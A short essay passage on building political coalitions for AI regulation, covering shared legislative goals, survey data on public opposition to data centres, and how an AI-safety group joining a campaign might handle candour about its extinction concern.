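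An alliance is easiest to hold together when its members want the same law. Parents and safety groups can both support laws that require independent testing and make companies liable for harm. A union might instead want retraining for workers and a ban on AI-related layoffs, neither of which would restrict the training of frontier models. Opposition to data centres depends on the alternative to a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% of voters wanted to ban data centres from their area when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules, transparency and help for displaced workers.

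A safety group that joins such a campaign needs to decide beforehand which concessions would satisfy it, because the company can choose which group to satisfy first. It also has to tell its partners that its main concern is extinction, or they may feel used when they find out. The London marchers avoided this problem by showing their different complaints openly, on placards that ranged from low-quality AI content online to human extinction. That range made the march easy to join but left onlookers unsure what the marchers wanted the government to do.
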